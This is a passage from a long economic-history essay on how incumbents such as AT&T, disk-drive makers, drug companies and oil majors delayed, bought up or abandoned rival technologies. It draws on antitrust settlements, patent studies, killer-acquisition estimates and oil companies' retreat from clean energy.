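The Air Force offered to pay AT&T to build the new network. Baran told Wired that the company replied that it would not work, and that AT&T was not going to compete with itself. He told O'Neill that after one long meeting, Jack Osterman of AT&T said, "damned if we are going to allow creation of a competitor to ourselves".

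Baran thought most of the resistance came from people not understanding his design. Senior engineers at headquarters had spent their careers on analogue equipment, and anything new had to work with all the existing equipment. The digital specialists at Bell Labs followed the design easily, but headquarters considered them impractical. Ed David, a Bell Labs executive, once brought Baran and AT&T's chief engineer together at his home and explained each man's points to the other. This account comes from Baran's recollections some thirty years later, and the people he describes had rejected his idea. If it is accurate, AT&T was partly protecting its business and partly, like the managers Christensen described, judging a new technology by the standards of the old one.

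AT&T's refusal did not by itself stop the project. In 1965 RAND advised the Air Force to go ahead without the company, and an Air Force review found the plan feasible. The Defense Department then decided that its own communications agency should do the work. Baran expected that agency to fail, so he had the plan dropped in 1966. Donald Davies had independently come up with the same method at a British government laboratory. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, adopted packet switching for its computer network, the Arpanet, which had four sites by December 1969.

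ARPA could not run a network permanently, so in 1971 it asked AT&T about taking over the Arpanet. AT&T declined, according to History of Computer Communications' *Commercializing Arpanet*. Telenet, a subsidiary of the contractor that had built the Arpanet's switching computers, applied to the FCC in October 1972 to offer a similar service to the public. The FCC approved the application, and Telenet leased its lines from AT&T. The country's second-largest telephone company bought Telenet in 1979 for about $58 million.

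### What the monopoly paid for

Bell Labs also produced the transistor, the solar cell, the communications satellite and the Unix operating system. Watzinger and Schnitzer count nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the main prize in computer science, for work done there. Few companies with competitors would pay for research in quantum physics. Tim Wu writes in Communications of the ACM that Bell Labs is in many ways the strongest case for monopoly in the information industries. Customers paid for the research through higher telephone prices, which Wu compares to a tax.

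AT&T licensed its patents fairly freely and worked hard to spread the transistor, according to History of Computer Communications. The transistor improved telephone equipment and gave people no reason to make fewer calls. AT&T's record therefore looks bad mainly where an invention seemed likely to reduce calls or let others into the network.

### The 1956 settlement and Bell's patents

The government tried twice to weaken the monopoly through the courts. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide Western Electric into three companies. AT&T built missiles and managed a weapons laboratory for the government, and the Defense Department lobbied to end the case. Under the January 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except communications services. It also had to license all its existing patents without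 charge.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) measured the effect by comparing later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on closely matched patents from other companies. Follow-on invention rose and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. In a 2017 version of the study, they put the overall increase at 17 per cent and found that young and small companies accounted for most of it.

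The difference between the fields probably comes from Bell's control of the telephone market. Outsiders could now copy Bell's telephone equipment for free but still had few buyers for it. Customers could not attach outsiders' equipment to the network until 1968, and Bell's own companies still bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982. AT&T could not shut anyone out of other industries, and the settlement barred it from competing in them.

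### The 1984 break-up

The Justice Department sued again in 1974 over Bell's refusal to connect rival equipment and long-distance companies. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, and on 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional firms. These firms had to give all long-distance companies equal access to their lines and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance business and Bell Labs. It may have accepted partly because the agreement offered a way into computing, which the 1956 settlement had kept it out of.

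Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated the breakup's effect on invention using patents that American inventors filed between 1974 and 1990. They compared the 232 narrow fields in which Bell had received at least five patents in the decade before the lawsuit with 6,144 neighbouring fields in which Bell had been less active. Patenting followed almost the same path in both groups until the breakup was announced in 1982, then rose by 19 per cent in Bell's fields relative to the others, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all American patents. Fields closest to telecommunications gained most.

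Companies outside the Bell System produced the whole increase in patenting. Firms that had never patented before accounted for 37 per cent of it, and firms already active in the same area for 51 per cent, so much of the new invention came from companies that had the skills but lacked access to customers. By 1986 Bell's former companies bought 58 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric, down from 92 per cent. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches, as the number of narrow categories with at least one new patent rose by 7 per cent relative to the comparison fields.

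The study compared Bell's successors with a composite of other companies whose combined patenting had matched Bell's before 1982. The successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the composite (24 per cent fewer), but about 16 more of the kind later inventors cite most (37 per cent more). *Fortune* reported in 1989 that AT&T had raised its research budget from about $2 billion to $2.7 billion since the break-up and still spent a tenth of the Labs' budget on basic science.

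Patents are a rough measure, since many have no commercial value. Other rules also changed at about the same time. The FCC loosened its rules on data services in 1980, and the Patent Office began granting software patents in 1981. Without software and data patents, the estimated increase is still 16 per cent. Telecommunications companies outside Bell also raised research spending from about 4 to 6 per cent of sales, which suggests they were inventing more as well as patenting more.

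The estimate of Bell's own decline is less certain. IBM makes up 49 per cent of the comparison group for Bell's total patents, and the government dropped a large antitrust case against IBM on the day it announced the Bell agreement. If IBM patented more freely after that, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline. The data also stop in 1990, too early to show whether Bell Labs could sustain its basic science for decades without the monopoly.

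The same method gives a similar result for the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, after which patenting in oil-related fields rose by about 15 per cent. Standard Oil had controlled the transport of oil, much as Bell controlled the local lines.

### How long one owner could hold technology back

AT&T's refusals lasted longest where an invention could reach customers only through its network. Its ban on outside devices stood for 57 years, and it kept control of dialling equipment even after that. It could not stop magnetic tape, which was useful without a telephone and reached the United States largely from Germany. Packet switching needed little from AT&T beyond leased lines, and the Arpanet was running within a decade of the company's first refusal. AT&T mostly harmed itself by staying out.

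Competition did little to loosen Bell's control of the network, because the FCC enforced AT&T's rules against outsiders for decades. That control weakened when judges overruled the FCC and FCC officials began to ask for evidence of harm. Transferring the local lines to new owners opened the telephone market, which free access to Bell's patents had not done. American courts have since faced a similar choice of remedies in the cases against Google.

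## Disk drives and drug projects: two measurements

Economists have measured how often incumbents hold technology back, and how much of their delay comes from protecting old profits rather than from high costs or slowness. They did this in industries with unusually good records, since neither question can be answered from one company's history. Mitsuru Igami of Yale University studied why established makers of computer disk drives were late to adopt smaller ones. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma followed thousands of experimental drugs to see what happened when a competitor bought them.

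### Why disk drive makers were late

Hard disk drives, which store the information in a computer, are a leading example in Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma*. By the 1990s the industry had moved through five sizes, from disks 14 inches across to 2.5 inches, and new companies had arrived with each size. Only about half the companies that made one size ever made the next, and those that did started about two years after the newcomers. The rest gradually disappeared as demand for their drives shrank.

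Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator’s Dilemma*, tested three influences on this timing together. Cannibalisation gives an incumbent a reason to wait, while preemption gives it a reason to hurry. The third influence is the cost of the change, which may be lower for an incumbent than for a newcomer because of its experience, or higher because large old organisations are slow to change. Because all three act at once, comparing launch dates cannot separate them.

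In a draft with the same title, Igami (2013) explained the method in detail. The data came from *DISK/TREND Reports*, an annual industry directory that covered 178 companies. Igami focused on the shift from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998 because both sizes went into desktop computers and competed for the same buyers.

Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between the two sizes. This determines how many sales of old drives an incumbent would lose by selling new ones. Igami then worked out production costs by assuming that each company chose its output to maximise profit. Together, these estimates give the profit a company would make in any year, for any number of rivals.

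In the last step, Igami modeled the industry as a game. Each year, a company making only the old drives could leave, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to add the new drives. A potential newcomer could pay to enter or give up. Every company considered its future profits and its rivals' likely moves. Nobody recorded the one-off costs, so Igami searched for the values that brought the choices predicted by the model closest to the companies' real ones.

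The change cost incumbents less than half as much (1.99) as newcomers (4.60), so high cost does not explain why incumbents were late. But a newcomer could recover about 4.00 by selling up later. If that 4.00 was simply the price of entering the industry, newcomers paid only 0.60 for the innovation itself and may have been better at innovating.

Igami then reran the model with one influence removed at a time. The table shows the gap between the shares of newcomers and incumbents that had adopted the new drives, averaged over the first half of the period.

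| Version of the model in the 2013 draft | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All three influences present | 10.3 |
| Incumbents ignore the loss of old sales | 5.3 |
| Companies ignore their effect on rivals | 16.5 |
| Incumbents and newcomers face the same one-off cost | 51.7 |

Without cannibalisation, the gap roughly halves. Igami attributed at least 51 per cent of it to cannibalisation in the draft and at least 57 per cent in the published article. The other two influences narrowed the gap. Incumbents would have been even later if they had not feared their rivals, and much later without their cost advantage.

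Igami removed cannibalisation by splitting each incumbent into two companies, one that made only old drives and one that was free to make new ones. This resembles the separate unit that Christensen recommended, but a unit whose managers must consider the parent's old sales has the same reason to hold back as the parent.

Fear of rivals mattered for only a few years. An incumbent's chance of adopting the new drives rose to 37 per cent a year as 1988 approached, then fell to about 1 per cent. By then about a dozen companies were making them, and another would have earned too little to cover the cost. Companies that made only the larger drives had all disappeared by 1998. The number of incumbents making both sizes peaked at seven and fell to four by the end, while the number of newcomers peaked at ten and fell to three. Replacing their own products seems to have worked for the incumbents that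 tried it, though stronger companies may have been more likely to adopt the new drives.

The model assumes that every company correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would change. In Christensen's account, managers failed partly because they did not see how large the new market would become. The model cannot represent that mistake, so if incumbents made it, their lateness would appear as a higher one-off cost. Igami also could not calculate standard errors for the cost estimates. The 57 per cent is therefore a good reason to think that protecting old profits was a major cause of delay, but it does not rule out Christensen's explanation.

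### Patents and trade barriers in the disk drive model

Igami also used the 2013 version of the model to simulate two policies and compared them with the industry's estimated path, which produced a net gain of $117.6 billion between 1981 and 1998. Buyers of drives received most of the benefit, and companies spent $39.5 billion on one-off costs.

The first policy was a broad patent. In 1986 Rodime, the Scottish company that first made 3.5-inch drives in volume, patented the idea of a drive that size. Several competitors paid for licences before an American appeals court ruled some of the claims invalid in 1995. Igami simulated a stricter rule, known to everyone in advance, under which only companies that adopted the new drives in the first year could ever make them.

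Seven of the eleven incumbents adopted at once, and no newcomer got in. Less competition cost buyers $18.1 billion, but the industry saved $25.6 billion in one-off costs, so the net gain to 1998 was 0.5 per cent higher. This advantage disappears when the draft's estimates for the years after 1998 are included, and the total gain falls from $229.9 billion to $217.7 billion. Incumbents that can shut out newcomers may therefore adopt a technology quickly and still leave the public worse off.

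In another version, a court surprised the industry by enforcing Rodime's patent in 1988. The gain up to 1998 fell by 48 per cent, because most companies had already paid to develop the new drives and buyers then faced a monopoly. The second policy, a ban on trade in drives between the United States and the rest of the world, reduced the gain by 15 per cent.

Mergers later reduced the industry from a dozen global makers in 1996 to three in 2016, according to Igami in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*. Simulations of that period suggest that authorities are roughly right to stop mergers when three or fewer companies are left.

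### Drug companies that buy a rival and stop

No disk drive maker could keep a new size off the market by buying one competitor, because dozens of companies could make it. A drug company is often better placed to block a new product this way, since a patent protects each drug and only a few companies may be working on the same kind of treatment.

In the early 2000s the American company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug with Acthar, which treats rare conditions including infantile spasms. Another company was developing Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, for the American market. Questcor bought the American rights to Synacthen in 2013 and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, alleged that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge" to its monopoly.

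In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) set out to measure how common such purchases are. They began with a model that adds the risk of failure and the cost of further development to the theory of buyouts. Suppose a start-up's drug needs another 40 to develop and has an even chance of working, in which case it would earn 100. Continuing is worth 10 on average (half of 100, minus 40), while abandoning the drug would recover only 5, so the start-up continues.

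A buyer with a similar drug might gain only 60 from the new one, because the rest would come out of its existing sales. Continuing the project would lose the buyer 10 on average (half of 60, minus 40), so it would stop. The buyer has to pay the start-up at least 10 and gets 5 back, so ending the project costs it a net 5. That is worth paying if the start-up's success would have cost the buyer more than 10 in profit.

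If the buyer's own skill could raise the chance of success to 90 per cent, carrying on would be worth 14 (54 minus 40), and it would develop the drug. Cheaper development should also make killer acquisitions rarer, but AI might reduce the cost of finding a drug much more than the cost of testing it in people, and that expensive testing is still to come when most start-ups sell.

When several incumbents sell similar drugs, each would prefer that another pay to remove the threat, like the members of Olson's groups. In the model, the chance that at least one buys the start-up still rises with the number of possible buyers.

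### The evidence from drug projects

Cunningham and colleagues used a commercial database that follows each drug project even after a change of owner. Their main sample contains 16,015 projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. Adding projects with no recorded activity after the start raises the total to 35,712 and gives similar results. For 22 per cent of the projects in the main sample, the company that started the project was bought by another.

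A purchase counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, or a project of its own, that treated the same condition in the same way. Two calcium channel blockers for high blood pressure would overlap, but a calcium channel blocker and a diuretic would not. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with one of the buyer's own drugs or projects.

Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers looked for signs of activity in each year, such as a new trial or a patent application. After the purchase, about 13.4 per cent of overlapping projects showed activity in a given year, compared with 17.5 per cent of the other acquired projects. The rate for overlapping projects was 23.4 per cent lower. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at much the same pace. The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated difference is 4.1 percentage points,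 but given the standard error it could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 7.8.

Buyers mostly ended these projects rather than just slowing them down. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no activity after the purchase. Among projects that did resume, overlapping projects did not differ from the others.

The pattern was strongest where the buyer had the most profit to protect. In markets with few existing drugs of the same kind, overlap reduced the yearly chance of activity by 6.5 percentage points, but it had no measurable effect in more crowded markets. Buyers were also less likely to stop a project when the patent on their own drug had under five years left, because generic copies would soon take that drug's profits. This result is less certain because it comes from a small sample and disappears in one of the two versions of the test.

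Overlap also influenced which companies bought which start-ups. Cunningham and colleagues compared each buyer with five other companies that had made acquisitions before, and found that a purchase was almost four times as likely when the products overlapped. But large companies have more products that could overlap with any target. When they compared buyers with companies running a similar number of drug projects, the estimated effect was less than a third as large, though still clear.

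### Deals just below the review limit

American companies must notify the antitrust authorities before completing a purchase above a certain size. For most purchases of small drug companies, the threshold was $200 million in 2000, and the government adjusts it each year. Purchases in which the two companies' products overlap cluster just below the threshold, while other purchases do not.

The drugs bought just below the limit also did worse. Among drugs from deals up to 5 per cent below it, owners eventually dropped 94.6 per cent and launched 1.8 per cent. Among those from deals up to 5 per cent above it, they dropped 83.3 per cent and launched 9.1 per cent. Better drugs might cost more, so the researchers repeated the test at an invented limit of $150 million and found no significant difference. A company that had misjudged a drug would have no reason to keep the price under the real limit,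 so the clustering is some of the best evidence that buyers acted on purpose.

### Other reasons a buyer might stop

Cunningham and colleagues considered several innocent explanations. One is that a buyer might discover after the purchase that the drug was worse than the seller had led it to believe. But a company with a similar drug should be the hardest to mislead, since it knows both the science and the market.

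A buyer might also have acquired several projects and kept only the best. The researchers tested this by looking at companies that had a single drug when they were bought, and found that the effect of overlap was larger there than among acquired projects as a whole. This test does not cover a buyer that compares the new drug with its own candidate and keeps the better one. But such a buyer would have as much reason to drop the weaker drug in a market with a lot of competition as in one with little, and the effect appeared only in markets with little competition.

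Buyers may have wanted the technology rather than the particular drug, in which case their later drugs should resemble the one they bought. The researchers compared the chemical structure of drugs that buyers started in the five years before and after each purchase, and found no increase in similarity to the acquired drug. Buyers did not cite the acquired patents more often either.

Buyers did not seem to be after the scientists either. Only 22 per cent of the inventors at the acquired companies went to work for the buyer. The patenting of those who did fell by about 30 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent for those who went elsewhere. This test is weaker than the chemical one because inventors could not be linked to particular drug projects in the data.

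The evidence was against the last possibility, that buyers were picking up failing projects cheaply. Overlapping projects had not slowed down before the purchase, and buyers paid about as much for them as for other projects, at least where the companies disclosed a price.

### How common killer acquisitions are

Nobody can observe a buyer's motive directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated the share of killer acquisitions from the development rates. They assumed that some overlapping purchases were killer acquisitions, with no chance of further development, and that the rest went ahead at the normal rate for acquired projects, 17.5 per cent a year. For the average rate among overlapping purchases to be 13.4 per cent, 23.4 per cent of them must be killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases are 22.7 per cent of all purchases, so killer acquisitions are about 5.3 per cent.

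If the normal rate is instead that of projects nobody bought, 19.9 per cent, the estimate rises to 7.4 per cent. The two estimates equal 46 and 63 purchases a year. A third method, which counts only the extra projects that stopped immediately, gives at least 29 a year. Cunningham and colleagues consider these estimates conservative, because a killed project might still show a little activity and a buyer's expertise might hide some of the harm.

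On these figures, fewer than one in ten drug acquisitions are killer acquisitions, but preventing them would keep about 13 more drug projects going each year, an increase of 4.3 per cent. The researchers compare this with the Orphan Drug Act, an expensive American programme of tax breaks and longer market protection for drugs that treat rare diseases. The Act led to roughly 25 more clinical trials a year, so the gain from preventing killer acquisitions would be about half as large.

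Drug companies also pay makers of generic copies to delay entering the market. The FTC counted between 10 and 20 of these settlements a year from 2004 to 2016. If the estimates are right, drug companies end competing projects more often than they pay to delay them. In disk drives, incumbents' reluctance mostly affected their own products, and buyers could get the new drives elsewhere.

In slides for a 2020 talk, Cunningham and colleagues stressed that killer acquisitions do not necessarily leave society worse off. The hope of a sale can encourage invention, but only if buyers pay more than a project would be worth to its inventor alone. It might also encourage near-copies of existing drugs, since those are what an incumbent would pay to remove. The researchers doubted that the hope of a sale was the best way to encourage invention.

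### Technology companies and AI start-ups

Large technology companies buy many start-ups, and Cunningham and colleagues suggested looking for the same pattern there. They cited early work with differing implications. In 2020, Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales studied "kill zones", fields where new ventures are no longer worth funding after a technology giant buys a company in them. Luís Cabral warned the same year that stricter merger rules could discourage people from starting companies. By then the FTC was reviewing a decade of purchases by the largest technology companies.

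Killer acquisitions are harder to measure in software than in drugs. Regulators require drug developers to run a fixed series of trials, which leaves a public record whoever owns the project. Software has no equivalent. Technology companies also often buy a start-up to hire its staff, then close its product. If an AI start-up's researchers moved to the buyer's own product, the drug study's measure would count their project as killed, even if the buyer had steered their work towards its existing business instead of ending it.

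Shelving an acquired product also protects the buyer less in software than in drugs, because another team can often rebuild a shelved program, while a patent stops other companies from copying a shelved drug. Buying AI start-ups to shut down their products would therefore probably be profitable mainly when the start-up has something hard to reproduce, such as exclusive data or a very large supply of computing power. Incumbents can also hedge by buying a minority stake in an AI developer, as several large technology companies have done, but this doesn't take the developer's products off the market.

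## Oil companies and rival energy sources since the 1970s

For more than sixty years, large oil companies have worked on technologies that could replace oil, and have usually sold or closed the projects within a decade or two. Most of this history concerns the oil majors, the largest investor-owned oil and gas companies, which include ExxonMobil and Chevron in the United States and BP, Shell and TotalEnergies in Europe.

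The major oil companies are rich and politically influential, but they never controlled energy the way AT&T controlled telephones. They compete with one another and with the state companies that hold most of the world's oil, and a solar panel works without a connection to anything oil companies own.

### Exxon's battery and solar businesses

One of the industry's first projects was an attempt to develop fuel cells that would have kept electric vehicles running on oil. Fuel cells turn a fuel into electricity by a chemical reaction, and they work best on pure hydrogen. Between 1958 and 1966 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for research on them. Shell and Exxon, then called Standard Oil of New Jersey, looked for versions that could run on diesel or kerosene, which would have let electric vehicles refuel from the existing supply network (Eisler 2024, *From petroleum to power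 sources*). The companies were shelving the idea by the late 1960s because the materials were not good enough.

When Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States in 1973, Exxon worried that carmakers might turn to electric cars, and saw battery research as a hedge. It had hired the chemist Stanley Whittingham in 1972 to work on anything related to energy except petroleum and chemicals. Within six months Whittingham had shown that lithium ions could slip between the atomic layers of a compound called titanium disulfide and come out again without changing it, which made a rechargeable lithium battery possible. Whittingham told Inside Climate News that Exxon's directors agreed to fund the battery within a week of hearing the proposal.

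Exxon's lithium battery was not ready for cars. One electrode was metallic lithium, and repeated charging left uneven deposits that could bridge the two electrodes, short-circuit the battery and set it on fire. Exxon planned to start with a watch battery for the Swiss company Ebauches. That battery could be fully discharged about ten times, whereas a modern car battery must last 500 to 1,000 charges.

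Exxon's venture arm, Exxon Enterprises, held about three dozen businesses outside oil, in fields from fax machines to lasers. One of its teams fitted a Toyota saloon with a hybrid petrol-electric drive and delivered it to Japan in 1981. In 1973 Exxon also founded Solar Power, which business historians describe as the first American company set up to make solar cells for use on the ground. It made the cells from silicon wafers that the electronics industry had rejected, and its early customers included operators of offshore oil rigs.

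Exxon gave up all of this within a few years. The price of oil peaked in 1980 and then fell for much of the decade, which reduced the budget for new ventures. A rising group of managers, including the future chief executive Lee Raymond, wanted to return to oil and gas. Exxon had also bought Reliance Electric in 1979 to manufacture its motor technology, but the FTC sued and Reliance's managers had little faith in the product. The Reagan administration was also phasing out solar subsidies. Exxon ended the hybrid project, sold licences to the battery work, sold Solar Power in 1984 and had closed Exxon Enterprises by the mid-1980s.

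Robert Hamlen, who ran the battery division, remembered being asked, "We're a multi-billion dollar company. Why do we need this?" Christensen's theory predicts this kind of question, because the market for watch batteries is too small to interest a very large company. The theory also fits the evidence better than the replacement effect does, since watch batteries could not have reduced petrol sales. Exxon Enterprises was the kind of separate unit that Christensen recommended, but it still depended on its parent's money. These explanations come mostly from former employees speaking decades later, and Exxon did not answer the reporters' questions.

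AT&T had kept Hickman's tape recorder secret, but Whittingham published the battery's chemistry in *Science* in 1976, so others could continue the work. John Goodenough found a more energetic electrode material, Akira Yoshino in Japan replaced the dangerous metallic lithium with carbon, and Sony brought the first lithium-ion battery to market in 1991. Whittingham, Goodenough and Yoshino shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Exxon's withdrawal may have delayed the battery by some years, but it could not have stopped it.

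### Batteries after Exxon

Exxon returned to lithium-ion batteries as a supplier of the thin plastic film that keeps the electrodes apart, and at one point sold about 35 per cent of the world's supply. In 2009 it announced a joint venture to make a tougher film, mainly for plug-in hybrids, which run on both petrol and a battery. It pulled out two years later. Eisler thinks Exxon probably decided that helping plug-in hybrids was not worth the risk of helping fully electric cars, which need the same film. But several chemical companies also made the film, so Exxon could not have protected petrol by leaving. Shrinking profit margins, which Eisler also mentions, seem the likelier reason.

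Critics have a better case that Chevron deliberately blocked a rival technology. When it merged with Texaco in 2001, it acquired a share in a venture that controlled large nickel-metal hydride batteries, the type used in later versions of General Motors' electric car, the EV1. Carmakers and hobbyists found these batteries hard to buy. The journalist Sherry Boschert suggested that Chevron might be suppressing a competitor to petrol, or that the venture might be waiting for a large order. The question mattered much less once lithium-ion batteries improved.

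By 2004 General Motors was recalling and destroying its EV1 electric cars. According to *Cold war computers, California supercars, and the pursuit of lithium-ion power* (Eisler, 2016), company officials had convinced themselves and regulators that the electric car of the future would use fuel cells. Joseph Romm, a former official at the US Department of Energy, saw carmakers' and oil companies' enthusiasm for hydrogen in those years as a cynical way to delay battery cars. The battery that revived the electric car came from the phone and laptop business, in which oil companies had only a minor part.

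### Climate research and climate lobbying

Exxon also did advanced research on global warming. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested its accuracy in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). In 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers, they found 16 separate projections of future temperature, dating from 1977 to 2003. Twelve came from models the company's own scientists built or ran, usually with outside researchers.

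They compared each projection with measured temperatures up to 2019 and counted it as accurate if the two agreed within a 95 per cent margin of error. One comparison used warming per decade. Another used warming relative to the extra heat that greenhouse gases had trapped, so that a sound model would not fail because of a wrong guess about future emissions. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the projections were accurate, depending on the comparison. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, give or take 0.04°C, which matched the projections of independent scientists. Company scientists also correctly expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

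In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and disparaged climate models. Supran and colleagues are not neutral, since two of them have given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies. But the temperature records are public, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

These results make it hard to argue that Exxon overlooked the danger of warming. Warming threatened its business because governments might restrict fossil fuels. Managers could not have learned from a climate model that solar panels were about to become cheap. Lobbying was the natural response to a threat of regulation, and the major oil companies' opposition is easiest to document in their lobbying.

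From 1989 Exxon, Shell, BP and other oil companies worked with coal producers, carmakers and electricity companies through the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against binding limits on emissions and publicly questioned the science. By 1995 its own technical advisers had told it that the basic science was well established and that the main rival theories were unconvincing. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol later that year, but the United States never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In notes for a meeting with the coalition, the State Department gave it some of the credit for his decision.

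A unanimous vote must have had other causes too, since some labour unions shared the industry's fear of losing jobs to countries without emissions limits. The coalition was also less united than it looked. BP and Shell had left by 1998, and it closed in 2002.

Later American rules met similar resistance. *Corporate climate lobbying* (2026) concludes that lobbying and lawsuits played a major part in the failure of the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule to limit carbon emissions from power stations. The Supreme Court suspended the rule before it took effect. By 2019 the electricity industry had still cut its emissions by about as much as the plan required for 2030, mainly because cheap gas had replaced coal. This shift suited oil companies that also sell gas.

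*How Fossil Fuel Industry Influence Continues to Erode U.S. Climate Policy* (Transparency International U.S., 2025) reports that the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association, gave about $7 million to campaigns in the 2024 elections, and that six of its large members gave more than $30 million between them. The institute also spent about $4 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. That year the government repealed a fee on methane leaks and weakened or stalled rules for cleaner cars, as the industry wanted. The spending may not have caused these changes, because the administration had its own reasons to favour oil. The sums are also tiny for companies of this size, since Shell alone earned $9.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

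### Transition, hedge or resist

Green, Hadden and colleagues (2022), in *Transition, hedge, or resist?*, asked whether the majors were moving away from oil at all between 2004 and 2019. They measured what the companies said about climate policy separately from what the companies did. Because companies disclose little about their political activity, the researchers took their statements from earnings calls, the regular conference calls in which executives report results to investors and answer their questions.

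The researchers coded the calls for the companies' positions on climate policy, from hostile to supportive. A policy brief, The 2035 Initiative's *Oil companies aren't cleaning up their act fast enough on climate*, puts the material at 1,747 calls and 16.1 million words. To measure behaviour, they used six kinds of operational data:

- greenhouse gas emissions
- flaring, which means burning off unwanted gas
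- energy efficiency
- the balance between oil and gas
- commitments to new production
- investment deals in low-carbon energy

None of the companies was shifting away from fossil fuels. The most ambitious were hedging by adding some solar, wind or electric-car business while keeping oil and gas at the centre. The brief's examples are Shell and Equinor, Norway's state-controlled oil company. The companies' actions often didn't match their statements. Between 2010 and 2018 their statements became less hostile to climate policy, but their business changed only modestly.

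Companies that had gone further into clean energy tended to be based in, or sell to, places with stricter environmental rules. They also had smaller refining businesses and belonged to more industry coalitions. The link with refining makes sense, because a refinery is worth little without buyers of petrol and diesel. The link with coalitions is harder to interpret, because a company might join them because it had already decided to invest in clean energy. The study covers only the largest investor-owned companies, and strict rules and an interest in renewables were both more common among the European ones, so it can't fully separate these influences.

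Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*. They scored each company every year from 2009 to 2020 on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosures and 11 for concrete actions. A company gained a point for a step towards clean energy and lost one for a step away from it. They set the threshold for clean energy investment at only 1 per cent of capital spending because oil majors had consistently spent less than that. By 2020, BP and Shell used words such as "transition" far more often, but pledges still outnumbered actions and spending on clean energy remained insignificant.

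The replacement effect explains less of this reluctance than one might expect. Suppose a company sells 3 per cent of the world's oil and starts an electric-car business that displaces 100 barrels. About 97 of those barrels would have come from other producers, so the company loses little of its existing profit, and its decision to enter should depend mostly on what the new business would earn. The industry as a whole loses all 100 barrels, so its trade associations have a stronger reason to fight electric cars than any one member has to stay out of the business.

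### BP and Shell change course

BP and Shell had already left solar power once, by about 2011. Eisler reports that in the early 2000s they were the world's second and fourth largest makers of solar cells. Then a shortage of purified silicon raised prices, new producers rushed into the market, and the recession that began in 2007 left the industry with too much capacity. Cell manufacturing moved to China. Shell had bet in 2006 on thin-film panels, which use much less material, but cheap silicon made them hard to sell.

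Their second attempt began with company-wide promises. In 2020 BP said it would cut oil and gas output by 40 per cent within ten years and raise low-carbon spending to about $5 billion a year. The same year Shell's chief executive, Ben van Beurden, told Bloomberg that people should not call Shell an oil company, according to *Study* (2025) in ExxonKnews, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against the industry.

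| Company | Earlier aim | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| BP | 2020: cut oil and gas output by 40 per cent by 2030 | 2023: cut it by 25 per cent. 2025: drop the cut and spend more on oil and gas |
| Shell | 2021: cut the carbon emitted per unit of energy sold by 20 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035 | 2024: aim for 15 to 20 per cent by 2030, with no target for 2035 |
| Equinor | Put more than half of capital spending into renewables and low-carbon energy | 2025: halve renewable spending and raise oil and gas output by 10 per cent |

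Shell abandoned its 2035 emissions target and weakened its 2030 goal when it published a new energy transition strategy (Gabbatiss, *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal*, 2024). In *Energy Transition 2025* (2025), the law firm CMS partly attributes the retreat by Equinor and most of the other oil companies it studied to shareholders' growing interest in returns. Pressure on BP increased when Elliott Management, a hedge fund known for demanding changes at the companies it invests in, took a stake in February 2025, according to Dow Jones' *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026).

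BP has since moved to sell much of what it built. In July 2026 The Irish Times' *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline* (2026) reported that the company was simplifying its business and cutting costs after its first-quarter profit had more than doubled in a year, to $3.2 billion. Harris-Davison (2026) reported in *BP eyes finalising sale of solar arm to Kuwait-backed wealth fund* that BP was in advanced talks that month to sell its solar business to an investor backed by Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund. Mishra (2026) reported in *Masdar to acquire 550MW Greek solar project from Lightsource bp* that the solar business agreed in October to sell a Greek project of more than 550 megawatts to Masdar, the state-backed energy company of the United Arab Emirates. Gulf states with large oil incomes are therefore buying some of the hedges that BP no longer wants. BP has also put its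 American biogas business up for sale. Its new chief executive, Meg O'Neill, is due to present a strategy in December 2026.

Shell still invests in low-carbon energy, but on a small scale. Shell (2026) reported that in the second quarter its renewables and energy solutions division received $429 million of the group's $4.2 billion in capital spending, about a tenth, and produced $79 million of the group's $9.8 billion in earnings. The division's share of spending fell to about 4 per cent in the third quarter, although Shell's recent purchase of a large gas producer had inflated the total. The company has also announced the sale of SPRNG Energy, an Indian renewables business.

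Exxon abandoned solar power when oil prices were falling, and BP is doing so while they are high. Low prices leave an oil company less money for side businesses, and high prices make drilling look like a better use of its money. The oil price alone therefore does not decide whether an oil company keeps its investment in a rival energy source. Both companies gave oil and gas priority in their budgets, and the major oil companies now also expect new customers for their gas, including the data centres that run AI.

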